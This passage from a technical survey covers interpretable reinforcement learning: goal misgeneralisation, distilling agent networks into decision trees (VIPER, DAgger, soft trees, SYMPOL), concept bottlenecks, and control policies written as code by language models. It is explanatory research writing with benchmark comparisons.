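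*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that standard training can fail this way when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the coin is away from the right end in one level in a thousand, and the agent loses all 10 points there, its average score falls by only 0.01. The paper proposes minimising the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, so that a rare level counts in full if the agent does badly on it. It proves that policies close to this optimum are robust to the failure, but developers still need a level generator that can produce levels that separate the two goals.

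### Predicting the goal from the training history

The goal an agent learns is somewhat predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 96 of these agents a second time, usually with a different target. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

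The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and those scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents also kept favouring the colour and shape of their first target after training on the second.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young assume that an object's value to the agent is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training on a target adjusts these two until their sum reaches a fixed level. Here is a simplified version with an invented level of 4:

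| Stage of training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After the first round, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. The second round has to add only 2 more, 1 to black and 1 to cross. A red cross is now worth 5 and a black cross 4, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer red crosses even though its latest training rewarded only black ones. If the agent had trained on black crosses alone, the value of black would have reached 2 instead of 1.

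In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for a larger set of 298 agents, each with a network of 4.8 million weights. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents that had one round of training, it predicted the preferences of agents that had two.

This comes closer to algorithmic transparency than anything in PPO's pseudocode, but the model needs data from many similar agents before it can predict a new one. Brown and Young tested only PPO, in one kind of maze, with one seed per agent. Some of their findings may not carry over to other tasks. Shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

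### Update rules that are themselves networks

DQN, A2C and PPO are at least short enough to read. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes replacing the human-written update rule with a neural network that determines how agents learn. Lehman (2025), in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, explains that a population of agents plays games while learning under this network. The researchers' program then uses the agents' experience to improve the network, and the cycle repeats. The resulting rule achieved the best performance to date, including on some tasks not used in its development. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale, one version of the rule took 60 hours to develop on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

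This training rule isn't written in a form people can read, so it needs a post-hoc explanation of its own. It has agents make predictions whose meaning the researchers didn't specify, and Oh and colleagues had to analyse these predictions afterwards. They found that the predictions capture upcoming events such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy will be.

Some learned rules can be turned back into formulas. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) notes that researchers derived a short update formula in 2022 by analysing an earlier learned rule. Unlike Oh and colleagues' rule, that formula has no memory of earlier training. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that symbolic forms don't scale well to rules with memory or many inputs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026)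 searches for update rules that are already executable code, so they don't need to be translated.

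## Readable policies made by copying a network or training a tree

A deep RL agent's weights, value estimates and training procedure explain little about it, so many researchers have tried to replace the network with something people can read, usually a decision tree. The two established methods are distillation, where they train a network as usual and then fit a tree to its actions, and direct training, where the tree itself learns by trial and error.

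### Who picks the states and who labels them

The simplest form of distillation is *behaviour cloning*. The trained network, called the expert, performs the task while a program records each state it reaches and the action it takes there. Using only these records, a standard tree-fitting method then looks for a tree that gives the same actions in the same states.

But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to states the expert never visited. Suppose the tree has a 1% chance of disagreeing with a CartPole expert at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of 500 steps without a disagreement is then below 1%. After a mistake, the pole may lean further than it ever did for the expert, and the tree has no examples of what to do in that state.

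*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this by training on states the tree itself reaches. The first round is the same as in cloning. After that, the tree performs the task, and the program records what the expert would have done in each state the tree reached. It adds these examples to the earlier data, fits a new tree to all the data, and repeats. In tests by Kohler and colleagues, cloning produced worse policies than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

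DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad, although a wrong action may cost nothing in one state and crash the craft in another. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights for this. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the expert's value for the state and the Q-value of the worst action there. In the earlier lander example, firing the main engine was worth 150 points and doing nothing was worth 50. An expert that always takes the best action values that state at 150, so its weight is 100. If all four actions are worth between 148 and 150 in some other state, its weight is only 2. VIPER draws a new training set from the stored states in proportion to their weights, so the first state is 50 times as likely to be drawn as the second. It fits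 a tree to this set in each round and finally keeps the best tree.

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why matching the expert as often as possible is the wrong aim. In a version with invented numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side passage near the left end leads to 30 points, and reaching the right end gives 29.5. The expert walks left and turns into the passage. A policy that always walks left matches the expert in every state but one, yet it misses the passage and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the expert at almost every step but earns 29.5 points, nearly as many as the expert.

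VIPER's weights wouldn't help in this corridor. They depend on the worst action, and in every state along the corridor some action ends the episode with no reward, so all these states get the same weight. The weights help when some states are more dangerous than others. Bastani and colleagues also proved a better guarantee for weighted training than for plain DAgger, but their proof requires a training method with properties that no decision-tree method has.

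### Experts without Q-values

The weights require a Q-value for each action. DQN estimates these, but PPO and A2C don't, so Kohler and colleagues don't use the weights with PPO experts.

Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. They borrow this from a variant of RL that also rewards a policy for staying random. In that variant, log-probabilities and Q-values differ by the same amount for every action, so that amount cancels in the subtraction.

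For a lander policy that fires the main engine with probability 0.7 and takes each other action with probability 0.1, the weight is log 0.7 − log 0.1, or about 1.9. The weight would be the same in a state where all four actions were equally good and training had left the policy with an arbitrary bias toward the main engine. With an ordinary PPO expert, then, the weight measures how strongly the action probabilities favor one action, which may have little to do with how much a mistake would lower the return.

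### What VIPER achieved

VIPER's best-known result is a tree that plays Pong. The expert it copied was a DQN that played from the screen and won every point. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree numbers for the position and motion of the ball and its own paddle. With 769 nodes, the tree also won every point, while a tree trained with plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do so. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree needed 127 nodes and DAgger's needed 3,459. On HalfCheetah, a tree copied from a PPO expert scored 4,014, close to the expert's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

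A tree of that size is impractical to read from top to bottom. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because a program can prove things about them. For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in simulation. A verification program then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. After they added one test at the top of the tree, the program proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network handled that starting position correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. They couldn't tell whether the network had faults of its own.

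VIPER's trees did less well in later tests. In 2018, a tree with three nodes could keep CartPole's pole up for 200 steps, but the current version of the task lasts 500 steps and starts with more randomness. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* reports average scores of 457 for VIPER trees with up to five levels of tests and 480 for those with up to eight. Unweighted copies with the same depth limits scored 446 and 476, so the weights made little difference for small trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also found that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

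### Cutting a copied tree down

A tree-fitting method keeps adding tests as long as they improve the match with the expert, even if they don't affect the return. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and even its CartPole tree grew far larger than the task requires.

Their pruning program runs the tree, counts how often the agent passes through each node, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. A rarely visited node can still be vital, for instance if it prevents an unusual kind of fall, so the program runs the tree again after each batch. If the average return has dropped too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately to find which nodes mattered. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change any decisions.

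The results on a lander with continuous throttle settings are encouraging but noisy. The full tree, with 1,024 leaves, averaged 237 points. The average fell to 138 at 116 leaves and then rose to 206 at 32 leaves. Some of this recovery may be luck, because scores varied by roughly 90 to 160 points between episodes, and a program that keeps any cut with a good enough score will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance.

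Before pruning, the copies scored about as well as their networks on most of the simpler tasks. They scored much lower on two simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, where the copy scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. But on the standard lander, the copy outscored its PPO expert by 233 points to 149. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network had learned quirks of its training experience that the simpler tree left out.

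### When a copy explains the original

In the lander result, the tree outscores its expert network by 84 points, so it is the better choice for landing a spacecraft. But the tree evidently acts differently from the network in states that affect the score, so reading it won't reveal why the network does worse.

The main limit of distillation is that the transparent copy can explain the network only where the two agree. A small tree captures the network's most common patterns, so it may well disagree with the network in the unusual states that a developer most wants explained. Even when both choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons. The Pong tree, for example, compared coordinates, while the expert it copied received only pixels.

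Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, measured the agreement for DQN, PPO and A2C agents on two Atari games. Their method first uses a network to reduce each screen to 16 numbers. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each number contributes to the agent's choice, and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state near the boundary between them and records the action the agent would choose there. It then fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to these boundary states.

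MsPacman has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so each readable policy for that game is based on only 36 labelled states. The linear regression has a further problem because it treats arbitrary action numbers as quantities. It predicts a number and rounds down, so 6.37 becomes action 6, but action 6 need not be a compromise between actions 5 and 7. Linear regression generally gave the worst scores and trees the best.

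In MsPacman, a logistic regression fitted to the PPO agent chose the same action as the agent in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In the other game, RoadRunner, a tree fitted to the DQN agent matched it in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the agent. As in the corridor, how closely a policy resembles the expert is not a reliable guide to how well it plays.

These trees are also hard to interpret because their features have no explicit meaning, as Qian and Zhao acknowledge. A typical test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. In Qian and Zhao's user study, 30 people with RL training worked out which action the MsPacman tree would choose in four states. People can do this by comparing numbers, without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. In Lipton's terms, such a tree may be simulatable, but it isn't decomposable.

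If the tree replaces the network it was copied from, the objection about agreement no longer applies, because the tree's tests fully determine the agent's actions. The tree is then a transparent model rather than a post-hoc explanation of the network. A deployed tree must perform well enough and be readable.

### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

If the aim is to deploy a tree, it would be simpler to train one directly, but this is hard with PPO and A2C because they improve a policy through small adjustments. A small change to a cut-off in a tree usually changes no decision in the training data, so there is no gradient to follow. A node also cannot switch gradually from testing one input to testing another.

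A *soft tree* avoids this by replacing each yes-or-no test with a probability. A node multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and sends the agent left with probability

$$p_{\text{left}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ sets how sharp the choice is. At a very low temperature the probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The agent mixes the action probabilities of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, instead of following one path through the tree. Every part of the tree can then be adjusted gradually, so PPO can train it like a network.

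Unfortunately, a soft tree is also about as hard to read as a small network. *Mitigating Information Loss* prints one for CartPole whose top node computes

$$-1.14\,x_0 - 0.30\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2 + 0.11\,x_3 + 0.99$$

from the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and turning speed. If all four are zero, the sum is 0.99. At a temperature of 1, one branch then gets 73% of the weight and the other 27%, and a reader has to follow both.

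Researchers therefore *harden* the tree after training, commonly by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node and one action at each leaf. In the example, the top node would then test only whether the cart's position is below 0.87. It would ignore the pole's angle, although that input's weight is nearly as large, and the 27% branch would no longer affect the action in the centre. In the paper's experiments with PPO, hardening reduced the average score from 500 to 128 on CartPole. On Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum up and hold it upright, the score fell from −310 to −1,343.

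Soft trees can also serve as copies of a network. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a DQN agent that heats a building. The agent receives the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and it chooses one of five power levels to balance comfort against the electricity bill. They grew the tree one node at a time, splitting the leaf that differed most from the DQN agent and leaving earlier nodes fixed. They compared trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes on two weeks of test data. Given enough nodes, the lopsided trees grown this way came closer to the agent's reward than full trees of the same size.

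In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) showed on a simple task, sorting points into four classes, that hardening does less damage if the temperature falls during training.

| Temperature during training | Accuracy of the soft tree | Accuracy after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
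| 0.01 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Falling from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

If training starts at a low temperature, the tree loses little performance when it is hardened, but the gradients are unstable, so it learns less. Lowering the temperature gradually avoids both the unstable gradients and a large loss from hardening. Moayyedi and Yang also kept the whole weighted sum at each node instead of a single input, which makes hardening easier but the tree harder to read.

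### A bridge policy with one decision

Moayyedi and Yang used this method to plan the upkeep of steel bridge girders. The state is the share of a bridge's girders in each of four conditions, from $s_1$ (best) to $s_4$ (worst). Each year the agent can do nothing or pay for maintenance (10 units per element), repair (100), rehabilitation (1,000) or replacement (2,000). It tries to minimise these costs plus the expected cost of failures over 200 years.

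They used PPO to train a soft tree with 9,216 adjustable numbers and penalised large weights, which pushes the unneeded ones towards zero. After hardening the tree, they removed the nodes that had no effect and the branches that no state could reach. A single decision was left. The agent repairs the girders if

$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 \le 3.88$$

and otherwise only maintains them. Over 1,000 simulated episodes this rule cost 1,594 units on average, about 3.5% more than the 1,541 for a PPO network with 4,745 weights. In a separate test, it cost 1,591 units, against 1,759 and 2,133 for readable rules from two conventional planning methods.

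The agent maintains the girders if the share in the best condition is above a cut-off between 0.68 and 0.71, and otherwise repairs them. Since the four shares add up to 1, the share in the second-best condition, $s_2$, hardly matters. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best, but this is too broad, because a bridge with 60% of its girders in the best condition and 30% in the second-best still gets a repair.

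The formula also shows that the agent never rehabilitates or replaces anything, even if every girder is in the worst condition. Moayyedi and Yang manually added a rule, like one an agency might require, that orders rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition. This lowered the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561 and added one node to the tree. Training with PPO had not found this improvement. The figures depend on assumed costs and rates of decay, and Moayyedi and Yang advise against using the policy on real bridges until the owners have checked those assumptions.

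### Training ordinary trees with PPO and A2C

The bridge rule is readable partly because its weighted sum has only two terms. With more inputs, a tree that tests one input at a time is easier to read than a weighted sum. SYMPOL, the method from *Mitigating Information Loss*, trains such trees directly, without training a soft version first and hardening it afterwards.

For every node, SYMPOL stores a score and a cut-off for each input. The node compares the highest-scoring input with its cut-off and gives a yes or no, so the agent acts with an ordinary decision tree throughout training. The algorithm treats these choices as smooth only when it calculates the gradient, a method called *straight-through* estimation. The gradient is therefore approximate, but people read exactly the tree that PPO trained. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* adds that adjusting all nodes together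 by gradient is an advantage over the usual tree-fitting methods, which settle one test before they look at the next.

Trees are less stable than networks during training, because changing the top test can send many states down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. The critic is still a neural network, but the finished agent doesn't use it, so the policy remains readable.

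The table gives average scores over 25 test episodes from five training runs. Higher scores are better. The copies of the PPO network are unweighted and have up to eight levels of tests. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part arm upwards. This version of MountainCar has continuous actions.

| Task | PPO network | PPO tree (SYMPOL) | Copy of PPO network | A2C network | A2C tree (SYMPOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
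| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −78 | −84 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 94 | 96 | 0 | 58 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −202 | −502 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 | 208 | −85 |

The directly trained trees had 50.5 nodes on average after pruning, and the copies had 291.6. On the first three tasks, the PPO trees did about as well as the networks. On LunarLander, they beat the copies but scored far below the 200 points that count as a solution. Ringer and Tokic's larger copy averaged 233 points on that task, so a tree can land the craft. A small tree that can do so is hard to find, and tests on one input at a time are a clumsy way to handle combinations of speed, height and tilt.

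Trees did better in grid worlds, where an input can be whether the next square contains lava. In one such task, which has a wall of lava with a gap in it, the PPO tree averaged 0.953 and the network averaged 0.760.

These results support the earlier point that PPO is opaque largely because its policy is usually a neural network, and they extend that point to A2C. The lander scores also show why people keep using networks.

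In DistShift, another grid world, the agent must get around lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL's tree solved the task consistently, but the tests in the tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the lava and the goal, both this agent and the network agents got stuck. After the researchers retrained the tree with random positions, it learned to find the goal. The failure is the same kind as in CoinRun, but here the researchers could see it in the tree before they moved anything.

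### Inputs that people can name

These methods depend on inputs that mean something to people. For games played from images, one solution is a *concept bottleneck*, which forces the policy to base its decisions on a list of human-chosen concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for nine Atari games. One part of the agent lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Another uses fixed formulas to calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. PPO trains a small network to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER turns that network into a tree, which becomes the policy.

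The relations matter more for trees than for networks. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the tree agents got worse on six of the nine games, while the network agents got noticeably worse on only one. A network can calculate a distance by subtracting one position from another, whereas an ordinary tree can only compare each position with a fixed number, so it needs many tests to approximate the distance.

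The trees scored at least as well as networks that played from pixels, but the researchers helped by removing concepts they considered irrelevant to each game and, in some games, adding rewards. In Skiing, for instance, the agent got extra points for approaching the gates and for speed. Without such help, both kinds of agent did worse than random play in Skiing.

In Pong, the tree revealed a fault that researchers had missed for years. In the state examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable guide.

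To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The tree agent fell to the level of random play, and so did DQN and PPO agents that played from pixels. A pixel network might also fail because the picture looks unfamiliar, so its failure is weaker evidence than the tree's tests, but it does show that the network depended on more than the ball. *Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, had not revealed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

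The researchers easily corrected the fault by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. A pixel network can't be corrected this way because it has no list of objects to edit.

The weak point is the step that finds the objects. Delfosse and colleagues took the object data from the game's memory instead of the image, so it had almost no errors. They also trained network versions of their agents on data in which 5% of objects were missing and positions were off by a few pixels. These agents learned about as well as with the original data in every game except Kangaroo. But a list of objects can also leave out important things. In MsPacman, it gives the positions of the ghosts but not the walls of the maze.

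## Policies written as code by language models

A *programmatic policy* is a policy written as source code. A program can calculate the distance between a ball and a paddle in one line, while a decision tree needs many tests to approximate it. Programs can also store earlier observations and repeat a calculation for every object on the screen, so they can express policies that no small tree can. Good programmatic policies are hard to find because programs, like ordinary decision trees, give PPO no gradient to follow.

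An early solution, from Abhinav Verma and colleagues in 2018, resembled VIPER. As Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, the method trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a program that imitated it. The programs switched between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that correct an error according to its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Verma's team first had to design a small programming language for the task. A new task usually required a new language, and the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. On many tasks, almost every random program receives no reward, so the scores can't guide the search.

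Gumin and colleagues designed one programming language for 14 games, including dodgeball and football. Their search tries short programs first and skips redundant forms. For instance, it tests only one of "if not b then A, else B" and "if b then B, else A", because they do the same thing. On a single laptop processor, this search did better than a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files and run code. Combining the two worked best, with the agent writing an outline and the search filling in the missing parts. But someone still has to design the language, and most recent work avoids this by letting a language model write the policy in Python.

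### Write, run, revise

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the positions, sizes and velocities of the objects on the screen in Pong, and the model wrote a Python function that returns an action. After the function played an episode, the model received the function, a record of the play and the score, and wrote a new version.

One version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. In the record, the paddle kept arriving late. The model therefore changed the target to

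$$y_{\text{target}} = y_{\text{ball}} + 5\,\Delta y_{\text{ball}}$$

where $\Delta y_{\text{ball}}$ is the change in the ball's height per step, so the paddle heads for where the ball should be five steps later. It also reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to 18. Nobody trains a network for the task, and the finished program plays without the language model.

Revisions often make a program worse. In 72% of the Atari episodes, the program scored below the best version found earlier in the same run, so the procedure keeps a copy of the best one.

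The feedback a language model receives after each run strongly affects the programs it writes. On the lander, Guo and colleagues compared three procedures, each with about 45 calls to a language model. The one that supplied episode statistics, typical failures and hints about the task produced programs that averaged 67 points, while the other two averaged 9 and 6. Some of that gain may come from the hints, which people wrote. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, using the same search with and without images of each program's behaviour. On unseen tracks in a car-racing game, where 100 is a perfect score, the programs scored 96 with the images and 79 without them, compared with 95 for PPO.

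### The lander, two model generations apart

Guo and colleagues' best lander program, which has 59 lines, came from a longer run of about 200 calls to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The program succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO, but its average reward was lower, at 144 points compared with PPO's 214.

Successes score at least 200, so these figures imply that the 30% of episodes in which the program failed must have averaged 12 points or less. The difference in success rate is also weak evidence. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes, and if they counted successes over the same ten, the program beat PPO by one landing.

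Newer models have closed the gap in average reward. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-6 Astra to write programs that control a lander with continuous throttle settings. The programs averaged 290 points and PPO averaged 228, so on this task a policy can be written as code without losing performance. In simulated wind, the averages were 278 and 148. The programs needed about 20,000 steps in the environment to reach a score that all the PPO runs achieved, while PPO needed about 2.1 million.

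Zhang and colleagues found that the programs beat the standard RL method on 15 of the 16 tasks in which the coding agent could try them out in the environment. The exception was a *StarCraft* battle of eight marines against nine, which the programs won 85% of the time and the RL agents 95%. In other tasks, where the coding agent had only recorded data, the programs had the best average scores in mazes and a simulated kitchen but fell behind on robots that need precise control.

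### Atari games

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, initially wanted to test game software using few resources and asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write a policy for Breakout. An early version stalled at a score of 387 because the ball, though always returned, had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex found this in a video replay and added a rule that shifts the paddle's target whenever the score has not changed for a long time, which raised the score to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments to play near the end of the game raised it to the maximum of 864.

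At first, the program read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Codex later replaced this part with code that finds them in the image by colour, and the new version also reached 864. The conversion took only about 14,500 steps of play, but as Weng points out, the strategy already existed.

Weng then ran Codex without supervision on 57 Atari games, three times from images and three times from memory for each game, for 342 runs in total. The scores are scaled so that 1 is the human baseline. After about a million steps, the median for the image runs was 0.32, well above PPO's. After almost 10 million steps it was 0.81, while two versions of PPO had reached 0.88 and 0.92. Taking the best of the six runs for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but this selects the runs after seeing their scores.

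The programs were relatively strong in Tennis, Bowling and Skiing, but PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Road Runner and some other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must carry out a long sequence of moves before scoring, one run produced a program that got 400 points by replaying 86 fixed moves. A person can read that whole program, but it records one successful route and hardly responds to what happens in the game.

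Ahmed and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write programs for six Atari games, with only 20 episodes per run. The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps. With 20 million steps, PPO beat the programs in Pong, Breakout and Freeway but lost in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Reporting only the first comparison would give a very misleading picture of PPO.

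### Robots that need exact forces

Programs do worst on simulated robots whose policy must set the force at every joint. In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) report that programs from Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat the best RL algorithm on 15 of 19 tasks, and that the four losses were all on robots of this kind. The programs did well with a robot arm whose actions specify where the hand should move, which is much easier to reason about in words than joint forces.

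Weng's four-legged robot, Ant, seems to be an exception because it scored above 6,000, in the usual range for deep RL. Codex first wrote a walking rhythm in which the left and right legs move in opposite phase, with corrections for the direction of the body. This version scored 3,162. The rest of the score came from a planner inside the policy. At every step, the program tests dozens of small changes to the next few movements in a simulation of the robot, then uses the first movement of the best plan.

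Ahmed and colleagues gave up on having a language model write the whole policy for simulated robots. Instead, the model writes a list of meaningful quantities, such as the body's posture or the difference between two legs, and a random search finds the weights that turn these quantities into forces. The HalfCheetah robot ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The Humanoid robot scored 473 points even though it moved 0.44 metres backwards, because the task also rewards staying upright.

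### How fair the comparisons are

These studies gave the language model very different information, and they trained the RL agents for very different lengths of time.

| Study | What the model received | Budget for the programs | RL opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Task description, images of behaviour, a starting program | 2,000 model calls | PPO and DQN, same number of episodes |
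| Guo and colleagues | Named inputs, failure statistics, hints | About 200 model calls, 1 million steps | PPO, 1 million steps |
| Weng, 57 games | Images or game memory | Up to 20 million frames | PPO, 10 million steps |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Atari | Object positions, sizes and velocities | 20 episodes | PPO, 100,000 and 20 million steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | The environment's source code | 1,600 episodes | Several methods, 2 or 10 million steps |

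Access to the source code can't explain most of the programs' lead over RL, even though the code contains the exact rules of movement and reward. Zhang and colleagues repeated the same 16 tasks without it. Programs written with access scored higher on eight tasks, lower on three and the same on five. Access made almost no difference on the lander (290 points with the code and 291 without). It helped much more with a two-legged walking robot, where the average was 296 with the code and 236 without.

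Object positions may matter more, because the PPO agents in most Atari studies have to learn from pixels what a ball is, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' programs start with a list that names it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, removed this advantage by giving the model only screenshots of browser games. Across 170 tasks, the model's programs made 48% of the possible progress on average, compared with 31% for a small network trained to play such games directly. But each program's score was the best of up to eight attempts, while the network had only one. When the model that wrote the programs played 31 of the tasks itself, the gap shrank to 32% against 26%, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

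Judging methods by their best attempt favours those that get more attempts. Ahmed and colleagues also report the best episode of each run, so one lucky episode can decide a program's score. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the coding agent gets a fixed number of practice episodes, and its best version is then selected on a hidden set of episodes and scored on a third set.

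Some RL agents may not have trained for long enough. In one of Zhang and colleagues' *StarCraft* battles, the programs won 99% of the time, while the standard RL method, which trained for about 2 million steps, never won. A second RL method first reached an 80% win rate in that battle after 2 million steps, in one run out of three, so the standard method's failure probably reflects its short training more than the limits of what RL can learn.

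The largest difference, which nobody can remove, is that a language model was trained on a huge amount of text about physics, control engineering and old video games before it is given the task, while PPO starts from random weights. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that their model could reproduce the layout of a published maze from memory, without internet access. They replaced the maze and generated random grid worlds in which the model had to work out what each type of square does. The programs still matched RL there, although neither method found a good policy on the two hardest grids.

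In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write policies for cooperative games from a description of the rules, without the source code, and paired up policies from separate runs. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs from GPT-6 Astra averaged 191 points with these unfamiliar partners, while the best RL method in the main comparison averaged 112. To test the model's memory directly, they asked it to name the six kitchens, and it could not name any. This makes it unlikely that it had memorised solutions, though general knowledge of how people share work in a kitchen would also help.

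This head start matters for claims about efficiency, because the 20,000 steps on the lander exclude everything that went into training GPT-6 Astra. It isn't a problem for someone who just needs a working policy, since anyone can use a pretrained model.

### Reading the programs

Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of their lander program. It divides the descent into three bands of height. In the top band, the program fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, and otherwise corrects the tilt:

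- fire the right engine if the angle is above 0.05 or the turning speed is above 0.1;
- fire the left engine if the angle is below −0.05 or the turning speed is below −0.1.

A reader can find a likely fault in these two lines. Because of the word "or", the angle alone can fire an engine. If the craft is tilted but already swinging back upright, the program pushes it further in the same direction, and it may swing past the vertical. The full program has cases for turning speed that may prevent this, and a reader with all 59 lines can check. Nobody could find such a fault by looking at the PPO network's weights.

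Guo and colleagues also suggest that longer searches produce simpler programs, because the length fell from 80 lines to 59. But their results table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter searches, which would mean the program grew. Line counts are also only a rough guide to simplicity. Gumin and colleagues have a one-line policy for a mouse that presses a button to fill the map with cheese and then collects it, but that line relies on sensor functions supplied by the game. Weng argues that 500 lines in well-separated parts can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another.

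Unexplained numbers are a more common problem than length. The command that reproduces Weng's perfect Breakout score sets 14 numbers. Some have an obvious meaning, such as 432, the score at which the first wall of bricks is gone. Others, like a shift of 12 pixels to break a loop, are there because they worked. Zhang and colleagues print part of a *StarCraft* program that also mixes clear and unexplained numbers. Its rule that a unit retreats when an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 map units is easy to follow. But the program also adds 0.35 to one direction of the retreat during the first 25 steps, with no explanation, and it identifies the map by checking whether its observation contains 136 numbers.

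A program that relies on a particular observation format is fragile. When Zhang and colleagues changed how much of a grid world the agent could see, the format of the observations changed and the existing programs almost always failed. After the language model revised them once, with no new play, they succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar in Flappy Bird, where reversing gravity required a new rule. Their programs handled stronger gravity unchanged, and several other changes to the game required adjusting only the numbers in the programs.

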